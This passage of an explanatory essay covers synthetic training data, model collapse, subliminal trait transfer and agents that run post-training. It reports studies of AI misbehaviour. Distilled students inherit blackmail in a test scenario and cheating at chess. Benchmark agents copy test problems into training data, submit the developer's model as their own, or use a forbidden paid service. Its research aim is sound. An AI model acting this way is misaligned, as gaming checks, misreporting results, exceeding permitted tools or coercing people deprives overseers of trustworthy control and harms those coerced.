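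The preprint *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that a new model trained on ten million unchecked answers from this output, 50 times the original training set, was worse than the model that wrote them. When a perfect verifier selected the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model matched the original at a threshold value of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that passes every right answer and roughly half of the wrong ones. By my arithmetic, only about a third of the selected answers were then right. Matching the original model is easier than reaching perfect accuracy, and wrong eigenvalues are probably wrong in many different ways, so they compete less with the right answer than one common mistake would.

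A second experiment found that a better model isn't necessarily a better verifier. Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles, and the researchers had different models choose which summaries to train on. Llama 3 was better at writing summaries, but its choices were about as useful as random ones. Training on Llama 2's own choices produced a model that beat the original. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 picked examples that were easy to learn from. It also had far more articles to choose from than it had originally trained on, and because the articles were real, the new model wasn't learning only from model output.

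### Why a verifier's errors eventually take over

One round of selection can help even if the verifier is somewhat wrong, but repeating it many times is riskier. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that is repeatedly retrained on the outputs a verifier accepts. In linear regression, with growing amounts of data, the model converges on the verifier's estimate. The real data matter less and less because they affect only the starting point.

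Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier accepts examples near 11, and each round of training moves the model a fifth of the way towards 11.

| Round | Model starts at 14 | Error | Model starts at 9.5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.00 | 4.00 | 9.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 12.92 | 2.92 | 10.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 11.98 | 1.98 | 10.51 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 11.03 | 1.03 | 10.98 | 0.98 |

The poor model gets much better and then levels off. The good model improves for two rounds but ends up worse than it started. A stricter verifier would get both to 11 sooner, but they would still end up there. The models can reach the truth and stay there only if the verifier has no bias.

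Reward hacking may be the expected result of repeatedly selecting outputs with a flawed verifier, and doesn't necessarily depend on a clever exploit. Stopping early therefore makes sense, because the first rounds can remove random error before the verifier's bias dominates.

Yi and colleagues tested the idea on a small image generator trained on only 500 real handwritten digits. A verifier kept the most realistic 10 per cent of its output for each digit. After 40 rounds of retraining, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. Without a verifier, the images deteriorated badly. The best verifier had been trained on all 60,000 real digits, and its selections passed some of the information in them to the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer digits stopped helping earlier or made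 the generator worse.

The researchers also retrained a 135-million-parameter language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds. When they kept only the summaries closest to human-written ones, the model improved and then levelled off. Retraining on unfiltered summaries barely changed its performance, so training without a verifier doesn't always cause collapse within 15 rounds.

Yi, Liu and colleagues note on their conference poster for *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that the theory assumes the verifier never changes. When a model judges its own answers, as DeepSeek-V4 does, the point it moves towards can also shift, closer to the truth or further away.

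### Where new information gets in

Running a program is the cleanest way to bring in outside information, because the result doesn't depend on how confident the model was. Zenil and colleagues make the same point about chess and Go, where a system can generate all its practice games but the rules determine who won.

*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that earlier work reported gains from methods that keep only reasoning with the right final answer, or that run programs in a game world. It finds fragile or negative results when models have to correct themselves using only their own judgment.

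Real data and people bring in information that a program can't, such as last month's news or whether a joke is funny. They also bring in bias, because a verifier trained on people's choices inherits their blind spots. A fixed, stronger teacher brings in information too. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if the other model has a stable source of data. Distilling from a finished teacher is a single step, so errors don't build up over repeated rounds of training.

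Searching through 50 answers instead of trying one can uncover a consequence of what the model has already learned, provided that a verifier can pick it out, but it adds no facts about the world.

### Does any of this hold for large models?

The claim that self-training must collapse rests largely on experiments with small models in artificial loops. Nemotron 3 Ultra has about 4,400 times as many parameters as OPT-125m, and neither its published scores nor those of the newer Nemotron Super, which it helped to train, show any sign of collapse. These results are enough to reject the claim in its general form, but they don't show that a closed loop would be safe at this size, because training used fresh web text, outside teachers and program-based checks at every stage. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs a frontier-sized model through many generations of closed-loop training,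 which would be enormously expensive.

The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that collapse also appears in medium-sized language models, larger than the usual toy examples, when researchers repeatedly continue their pretraining. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that trained on their own attempts at programming problems. Their performance rose and then collapsed, even though a program graded every attempt. The researchers tested one model family with one fairly basic RL algorithm and don't claim that the result is general, but it shows that an outside check doesn't always prevent collapse. A grader that only checks whether the code works doesn't reward a model for keeping several ways of writing it.

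Even if a verifier marks every answer correctly, the training problems can become narrower, or the model can stop learning from them. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work on models that set their own problems, which found that the rule for admitting new problems to training affected stability more than the design of the reward did.

A gradual loss of variety seems a more realistic danger for large developers than sudden failure. Schaeffer and colleagues think that standard practice avoids catastrophic collapse, but they take the loss of rare material seriously. In a 2023 experiment that Wang, Niu and Li describe, a language model's output stayed mostly coherent over the generations but became less diverse, even though new real data kept being added. RRV and colleagues saw a mild loss of variety after a single round of RL, when their model solved fewer hard maths problems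 in 64 attempts than it had before.

Ordinary benchmarks could easily miss the loss of rare material, because they mostly give one score for fairly common kinds of question. A developer could instead set aside human writing in small languages, unusual dialects and obscure subjects, and measure how well each generation of models predicts it. If the prediction error rises while benchmark scores improve, the models are losing the rare material first, as the simple calculations predict.

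## Traits that pass from one generation to the next

A student model often learns more from its teacher than the developer intended. It may copy the teacher's tone, political slant or even name. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues studied this systematically in *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) and called it passive inheritance.

### Habits that are easy to see

The most obvious case is a model that names the wrong developer. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 20,000 ordinary prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen model on the answers. The Qwen model then identified itself as Gemma. Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or a few related names and trained the Qwen model again, and the new version no longer identified itself as Gemma.

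Gemma's distress was harder to remove. Gemma tends to sound distressed when a user keeps telling it that it's wrong, and the Qwen student picked this up. A judge model rated the most negative passage in each reply from 0 to 10. After Conmy filtered out every training answer with any sign of negative emotion, the student still averaged 0.68. A stricter filter, which removed about twice as many answers, lowered this only to 0.63. Most of the student's distress was mild, and much milder than Gemma's, but it was above the level of a student taught by Llama. Removing the Gemma name made no difference, so the student wasn't just imitating what it had learned about Gemma elsewhere.

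Political habits can also pass between model families. Qwen3.5-9B refuses to answer questions on subjects such as Tiananmen or the Uyghurs, or repeats the claims of Chinese state media. In Conmy's test, it denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B denied about 1 per cent before training on Qwen's answers and about 35 per cent afterwards. Conmy had removed every answer that a classifier marked as sensitive in China, but it marked only 4 of the 20,000. Early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may be responsible for the change.

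### Why deleting the examples often fails

Google's researchers had the same problem with Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes training the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3, an open model, and varying only which models wrote the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the student often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Neither trait persisted when the student trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from Qwen and DeepSeek models.

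The researchers traced the doubts about the year to 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and the blackmail to 540 prompts that involved role-play. In each case, using Olmo's answers for just those prompts removed the trait, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

Conmy found a similar result with Gemma 4 31B as the teacher and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super as the student. In this test, an agent reading company email discovers an affair it could use as leverage, and Gemma resorts to blackmail almost every time.

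| Training data for Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None of Gemma's answers | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to all 20,000 prompts | 25.8% |
| The same, without the 844 role-play prompts | 26.2% |
| The same, with Qwen3.5-9B answering the role-play prompts | 8.7% |

A likely reason is that deleting examples leaves the student to infer how to behave in those situations from the remaining answers, which come from the same teacher. A replacement answer shows the student a different way to behave. Google DeepMind thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, which would explain why a filter for blackmail finds so little to remove.

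Models don't always inherit traits this way, though. When Conmy trained a pretrained Qwen model on Gemma 4's answers in the same way, the Qwen model blackmailed in at most 1 per cent of attempts.

### Subliminal learning

In the experiments above, the answers may still have contained faint traces of the trait. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a trait passes through data that has no visible connection with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026, according to Scientific American.

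In the main experiment, the researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and ask it to continue sequences such as "192, 437, 362" with more numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the model that the teacher started from, on the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says "owl".

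The effect also occurs with computer code and written reasoning, and with a teacher that acquired its preference through fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original study found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Later teams have reproduced it many times. In one experiment from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time.

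### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the same parameters as its teacher will move in the teacher's direction whatever text it trains on. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the teacher's training changed its parameters by a small amount Δ, and let g record how sensitive one of the model's outputs is to each parameter. The teacher's output has then changed by about g·Δ. A student that takes one small step of size η to match this output changes its own parameters by

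η × (g·Δ) × g

To see whether that step goes the teacher's way, multiply it by Δ:

η × (g·Δ)²

A square is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or sideways, but never away. For example, if Δ is (1, 2) and g is (3, −1), then g·Δ = 1 and the result is η. A student with different starting parameters has different sensitivities. If the gap were the same but its sensitivities were (−1, 0), the result would be −η, and learning to match the teacher's numbers would move it away from the teacher's preference.

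The proof gives only a direction. It doesn't say how far the student will move, or that anybody would notice the trait.

The original study found no transfer when the teacher and student had different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined this further in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models whose training history is public. For each pairing, they trained many students with different settings and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

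| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median effect among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training text, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
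| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters. Transfer between different models is therefore possible, but usually too weak for a smaller experiment to detect. In the OLMo family, sharing only the starting parameters gave no clear advantage over sharing nothing, so having the same finished base model seems to matter most.

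That is the usual situation when a company merges specialists into one model, as DeepSeek and NVIDIA do. Tang and colleagues also found subliminal learning in on-policy distillation, where a few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90 per cent of the effect of 20,000. Nobody has shown that subliminal learning has happened in a commercial model, but the conditions for it are common.

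### A fragile effect, or a general one?

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. It keeps the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to each parameter matrix. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while the smallest LoRA addition, with a rank of 1, has 8,000.

Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, and concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA. Transfer also depended on context. One student model trained to prefer wolves chose them 50.4 per cent of the time when its instructions matched those used in training, but only 12.9 per cent of the time with no instructions. The untrained model chose wolves 8.9 per cent of the time.

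Feng and colleagues argue that the first result came from using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks worked best. Full fine-tuning on 25,800 sequences still transferred almost none of the preference, and the student chose the cat 3 per cent of the time. Full fine-tuning on 500,000 sequences transferred it strongly, but repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect. Their explanation is that a student with many adjustable parameters can memorise a small dataset, but when it can't memorise the data, the simplest way to fit the numbers is to become more like a model that prefers cats.

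This explanation seems to fit the evidence better, and it is less reassuring. Developers fine-tune on millions of examples, so full fine-tuning may not protect them. But they usually mix data from several teachers, a setup these experiments don't test.

### What the student learns

In an interview for IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Cloud said of subliminal learning, "We don't know exactly how it works." *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposed an early explanation: a model has too little internal space to keep all its tokens separate, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. One reader objected that random directions in a model's large internal space hardly overlap. Later work found that the preference still passed between models when researchers left out the numbers linked to it in this way.

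In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how the instruction to love cats shifted the teacher's internal activity, and how fine-tuning shifted the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions, and undoing the student's shift removed over half of the inherited behaviour. A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. The theory that students learn the teacher's steering vector also predicts which preferences they will inherit. For four of the 16 animals tested, the vector couldn't produce the preference by itself, and students didn't acquire those preferences from numbers either.

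Much of the signal may be quite simple. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that kept only the frequency of each number, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer survived in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

A single vector probably can't explain everything that passes this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried more complicated traits.

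| Trait | Data from the teacher | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a phrase | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% correct | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Predicting the output of a small random network | Word lists and unrelated answers | – | 38% of variation explained | 92% |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a woman's name in it | Numbers | – | 23.5% | – |
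| Cheating at chess | Numbers | 10.9% of games | 58.3% | 100% |

The best steering vector raised the letter-counting score to only 48.8 per cent. In every task except letter counting, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as the words it chose. For the random network, a student trained only on the words learned the format of the answers but nothing about the network.

### Inherited misbehaviour

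The chess result is the clearest demonstration here that reward hacking can pass from one model to another through harmless-looking data. The model faced an opponent it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Students trained on numbers from an ordinary model cheated in at most 7.3 per cent of games, so training on numbers did not in itself cause the cheating.

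Worse behaviour can also pass from one model to another. Hughes reports in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* that the original study found violent tendencies in student models whose training data contained no references to violence. Separate experiments cited by Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Together these results suggest that a narrow mistake in training one model could give its successor a much broader fault. Researchers have demonstrated the steps, but whether the whole sequence has happened in a real development pipeline is a matter of inference.

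Values can also pass through a model's choices, as when models trained with biased rubric judges picked up the bias. Feng and colleagues studied a less obvious case, in which a model with a preference for owls helped select pairs of existing answers but wrote none of them. Students trained on the selected pairs could still acquire the preference. Models that filter data or label preferences may therefore need as much scrutiny as models that write training data.

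Traits don't usually grow stronger as they pass from one model to the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output. The seven traits they planted, listed in a post of the same name, included sycophancy, hopelessness and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. In supervised fine-tuning and in training on synthetic documents, the traits mostly faded or stayed about the same.

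The most serious worry is that a misaligned model could deliberately shape its successor through the data it writes or the grades it gives. Dubiński and colleagues mention models with secret loyalties, which behave normally until they can favour some person or government. The French experiment is a harmless stand-in for this. The student learned when to switch language from data that contained neither names nor French, although it failed to switch for more than three-quarters of the relevant prompts.

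But the teacher wasn't trying to influence its student in any of these experiments. A model that tried to pass on a trait would need enough control over the training data, and the trait would have to survive later training and testing. The results make the concern reasonable, but they give little evidence of how likely this is to happen.

### Synthetic data as a means of alignment

Synthetic data could also make models safer. A developer knows very little about most of the text in a web crawl, but can decide what a helper model writes and inspect it before training. In principle, the developer could leave out dangerous knowledge, so that the trained model would not have it to reveal even if a user got past its refusals. The developer could also include examples of good conduct in a wide range of situations, test the model in others, and add more examples for the situations it handles badly.

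Subliminal learning is a serious objection to the claim that developers can catch unwanted traits by inspecting training data. In that experiment, a model that liked owls generated number sequences, and a second model trained on them came to like owls too, though nobody could have found that preference by reading the numbers. A model sheltered from harmful material might also fail to recognise a dangerous request. The claim that developers can teach good conduct through training data has better support. Constitutional AI did so by training a model on its own rewritten answers, and two of Conmy's experiments also suggest it is possible.

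In the blackmail test, better answers to 844 prompts cut the rate of blackmail by two-thirds. In another experiment, Conmy wrote 660 prompts about China and added them to the 20,000 that had taught Llama to deny facts. When Qwen answered the new prompts, Llama's rate of denial rose to 48 per cent. When Gemma answered them honestly, the rate instead fell to about 5 per cent, although the honest answers made up only 3 per cent of the data. Google DeepMind similarly concludes that a behaviour is easier to pass on to later models once one model has learned it.

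Conmy compares this kind of repair to whack-a-mole, because each batch of answers corrects one known fault. The batch doesn't help a developer work out which other faults to look for. If traits tend to fade or hold steady over generations, as Roe and colleagues found, developers may also need to reinforce good ones.

### Comparing the safeguards

A provenance record lists which model and version wrote each example, what instructions it had, and which models filtered the result. The instructions belong in the record because they may be the only difference between a harmless set of numbers and one that passes on a preference. The teacher's base model belongs there too, because transfer is strongest when the student shares it. A record doesn't prevent inheritance, but developers need one to find and replace a bad teacher's answers.

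Choosing a teacher from a model family unrelated to the student's greatly weakens subliminal learning. It is much less effective against traits that leave faint traces in ordinary answers, such as the distress Qwen picked up from Gemma. Using such a teacher can also make the student less capable. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports that training on another family's answers hurt performance most on problems that need a lot of reasoning, and that only part of the loss came from the teacher being weaker.

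A developer can detect unwanted traits, whatever their cause, by testing the student itself and not only its teacher. In Google DeepMind's experiments, students doubted the date less often than their teachers but blackmailed more often. Test results also depend on how the questions are asked. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite in everyday answers. A test of the French-speaking student that used only men's names would have found nothing.

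Some newer methods look for traits without relying on asking the model the right question. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that comparing a model's internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning can reveal what the training was about. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that the changes training data would make to a model correlate with the steering vector used to generate the data. That might let developers detect a hidden trait before training, though it is only a promising early result.

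The last option is to add examples written by people to the student's training data. None of these studies tested this, but Google DeepMind's mixtures of answers from different models suggest what might happen. As Olmo's answers replaced Gemini's at random, the student's doubts about the date fell roughly in proportion. Blackmail was harder to reduce, and using Gemini's answers for just 89 safety prompts out of 10,000 increased it. Adding human text in general would therefore probably dilute some traits and leave others almost unchanged. Human answers would help more on the prompts where a test has already found a problem, and a provenance record would show which answers to replace.

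## Models that run the training work themselves

When a model only writes questions or grades answers, people still plan the training, choose the teacher, mix the data and start the run. An agent can take over this work too, deciding what the successor should train on, writing the code, running the experiments, reading the results and choosing what to try next.

The usual test gives an agent a pretrained model, limited computing power and a score to raise. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) combines four small open models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks into 28 tasks. For each task, the agent gets internet access and ten hours on a single NVIDIA H100 chip, but no starter code or training data. It may use almost any method, but it mustn't train on the test questions, change the evaluation code or submit a different model. A judge model checks for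 violations, and any run with one gets the starting model's score.

### One run from start to finish

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the score of Google's Gemma 3 4B on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. It listed seven tasks and tested Gemma on 20 problems before training it. Gemma solved none of them. Claude then searched the web for a dataset of programming exercises and wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that filtered out examples matching the test.

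The first training run used 203,178 examples and hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38 per cent complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. The evaluation then crashed because a configuration file was missing, so the agent downloaded it. The model now solved 28.7 per cent of 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, the agent started one more run on 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3 per cent. The attempt cost $4.62 in model fees, plus up to about $30 for the chip.

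The agent's engineering was competent apart from one bad decision. At the logged speed, the first run would have taken nearly 15 hours, more than the budget allowed, and the agent could have worked that out in the first few minutes.

### How far the scores have risen

The overall score gives each benchmark the weight

w = 1 / (official score − untrained score)

where the official score belongs to the version that the model's own developer trained to follow instructions. With these weights, an agent's position between the two overall averages equals the average share of the gap that it closed on each benchmark. The last column of the table gives that share.

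| What produced the score | Overall score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 7.5 | 0% |
| Untrained models, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (March 2026) | 23.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 27.2 | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2 | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer (November 2026) | 39.0 | 72% |
| Developers' official versions | 51.1 | 100% |

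The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a score of 27.9 for the best agent, compared with 23.2 in the March version. The benchmark's organisers tightened its defences against cheating in July, so scores from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable, though those of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. Small gaps mean little, since two papers from November quote different official scores for Claude Opus 4.8, 32.90 and 33.84.

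The second row shows that the first gains are easy. Pretrained models get many questions wrong because they answer in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt fix much of that without any training. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to score about 30 fairly easily, but thought that approaching 50 would take distillation, reinforcement learning (RL) or new methods.

Results also vary widely between the benchmarks behind the average. GPT-5.6 Sol's models averaged 94.4 per cent on BFCL, which tests whether a model can write a correct call to a tool, compared with 85.0 for the official versions. On AIME 2025, a maths competition, they averaged 7.5 per cent against 29.2. An agent can also specialise a model for one benchmark at a time, while the official version has to handle a wide range of tasks. So the results show that agents can now do narrow tuning very well, but they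 are much weaker evidence about whether agents can make a generally useful model.

Agents also tend to stick with their first idea. In the March experiments, every agent relied mainly on SFT, and only Claude models tried GRPO. The agents rewrote their training scripts up to ten times, but mostly to adjust the data and settings.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system designed to break this habit. One agent chooses possible strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers. Others then change one part of the training process at a time, so that they can tell what caused a gain or a loss. The system switched strategy 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for Claude Code. With the same underlying model, GLM-5.2, it scored 39.0, compared with 31.7 for Claude Code. Much of the improvement came from giving the agent access to what human researchers had already tried.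 In tests on the smallest of the four models, leaving out the library lowered the score by 5.3 points, and allowing several changes at once lowered it by 3.6.

### Cheating on the way to the target

Rank and colleagues audited the agents they had added later and found 23 cases of contamination across five of them. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March, had the most, with 12 cases in 84 runs. In one case, it copied HumanEval problems into the training data and renamed the functions. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train one model, then submitted the developer's official version instead.

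Some violations may happen because the model no longer has access to the rule. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. After more than four further hours of failed attempts, it used the service to generate data anyway. The researchers think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could still access.

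A biased judge can push a successor in the wrong direction, but an agent that runs the training controls both the data and the evidence people use to assess the result. If it trained the successor on the test, the training would look successful. The agent may also choose which teacher the successor learns from, and so which habits it could inherit. In one set of 28 runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose to distil from a larger model ten times, while GPT-5.5 never did.

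### Training models to train models

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to post-train LLMs. They turned research papers and existing evaluations into 281 practice environments, had stronger models work on them, and kept 324 of the recorded sessions. Fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 under the same conditions.

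Much of the gain was in reliability. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model managed a valid training run in only 15 of the 28 tasks, and afterwards it did so in all 28. It also learned to set the marker that ends an answer. Agents often overlook this, and the models they train then can't stop writing. The Qwen model stayed weak at raising AIME scores, because the stronger models had seldom improved a model on hard maths and the filter had removed their failed attempts.

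The choice of sessions made a large difference. On a shorter version of the benchmark, scored from 0 to 100, the fine-tuned agent reached 30.7 when the researchers removed only sessions with bad working habits, and 26.1 when they removed only those that hadn't improved the target model. The second filter alone can leave in successful sessions that contain poor decisions. Using both filters gave 53.3.

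In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to separate good decisions from bad ones within each session. They collected 350 successful sessions and divided them into about 90,000 decisions, such as picking a dataset or changing the approach after a poor result. GLM-5.3 judged each decision three times and found 7.6 per cent problematic. They then fine-tuned GLM-5.3 on the sessions, but didn't train it to reproduce any message linked to a decision that failed their selection rule. Those messages stayed in the text as context, like the weaker answers in NVIDIA's chat data for Ultra.

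GLM-5.3's score rose from 36.6 to 45.6 when it imitated whole sessions, and to 48.2 when it learned from selected decisions. These averages cover six benchmarks instead of seven, so 48.2 doesn't show that the agent nearly matched the official models. GLM-5.3 also judged the decisions it would learn from. An outside check limited this risk, since a session counted only if the model it produced had closed more than half of the gap to the official version.

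Agents can practise on a wider range of machine-learning problems too. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, started with 1,000 topics and had GPT-5 turn them into 555 working tasks, each with a simple program for the agent to improve. On 35 per cent of the tasks, GPT-5 never beat the starting program. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 17,000 of GPT-5's attempts. The models' scores on one benchmark rose by a relative 6 to 9 per cent. On another, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.13 to 0.42, but varied a lot between repeated tests. Attempts by the open Qwen3-32B also worked as training data for the two larger fine-tuned models, so the method doesn't depend on a closed model.

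### Predicting an experiment instead of running it

All these agents learned by imitation. RL could in principle take them further, but it needs a score for every attempt, and here each score requires training a model. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, worked out what that would cost. Training a model of 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on one of NVIDIA's B200 chips. A modest RL run with 100 updates, 32 situations per update and 8 proposals for each would need

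100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 proposals, and 25,600 × 45 = 1,152,000 chip-hours

which comes to over $16 million.

They replaced most of the experiments with predictions. In their system, a proposer (Qwen3.8-27B) suggests a change to a small model's design or training. If b is the small model's usual prediction error and ℓ its error after the change, the gain is

g = b − ℓ

A second model, the predictor GPT-6 Sol, estimates g from the records of real experiments in its prompt, and the proposer's reward is based on that estimate. The predictor's parameters never change. Three times during training, the researchers ran some of the proposals the predictor had rated highest and added the measured results to its records. The system used 200 real experiments in all. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote the code.

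The table shows real results for four proposals in each of 60 new research situations involving ordinary language models. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Proposer | Average gain | Harmful proposals | Situations where the trained proposer did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 70.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol, shown 300 experiments | 6.2 | 29.6% | 51.7% |
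| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 39.2% | – |

On average, the trained proposer gained nearly three times as much as GPT-6 Sol, but it did better in only slightly more than half of the situations, so a few big improvements must account for most of its lead. That may suit a developer, who only needs to put the best idea into the next model, but it also makes the average less certain. In 18 situations with diffusion models, the trained proposer's lead in average gain was smaller, but it beat GPT-6 Sol with records more often, in 72.2 per cent of them.

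The saving is also smaller once RL is included. Generating the training data cost $40,100, compared with $60,000 for the 300 experiments shown to GPT-6 Sol, but data generation and RL together cost $56,100.

Lin and colleagues also trained a proposer with a predictor whose records were never updated with new experiments. At first, this predictor picked the better of two proposals 72 per cent of the time. By step 128 it was right only 37 per cent of the time, worse than chance, because RL had steered the proposer towards ideas that the predictor overrated. The predictor rated one change to the training algorithm of a small model called NanoChat as helpful, when it was actually harmful. By step 64 that change made up 79 per cent of the proposals for NanoChat, up from 30 per cent. In the main system, where the researchers ran the experiment and added the result to the predictor's records, the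 share fell to 8 per cent.

This is the same problem that rubric judges have, except that here anyone can get a real answer by running the experiment. The proposer learned to choose better experiments, but it still depended on real results and on two stronger models from another company.

### Research without a score to raise

Open-ended research has no ready-made benchmark, because part of the job is deciding what counts as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that writing code and running experiments was no longer what held the agents back.

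In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. These ratings were made by Anthropic's own models, which may be biased when judging a related model's work. Humans still supervised Claude when it led, and the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research and development.

Simple arithmetic shows why those two findings are compatible. If models do a share f of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

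1 / (1 − f)

With f = 0.26, the speedup is about 1.35. To double the pace, models would have to do half of the work, measured by the time it used to take. The real effect could be smaller, because supervising Claude takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is also the company's own measurement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

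### Does the loop sustain itself?

A self-sustaining loop would need each generation of models to make the next one better at making models. None of these experiments tested that. Gao and colleagues say they haven't used their trained agents to produce improved successors. The agents had 9 and 35 billion parameters and trained other models with at most 4 billion.

Even a few successful rounds wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose the first round brings a gain of 1, and each later gain is k times the one before. If k is below 1, the total gain after any number of rounds stays below

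1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If the first gain is 1 and each later gain is k times the one before, the total never passes 2 when k = 0.5 and never passes 10 when k = 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. With k = 0.9, the first four gains are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, which would be hard to tell from steady progress in noisy data. A better agent finds more improvements, which raises k, while the easiest improvements run out, which lowers it, and nobody has measured how these two effects balance.

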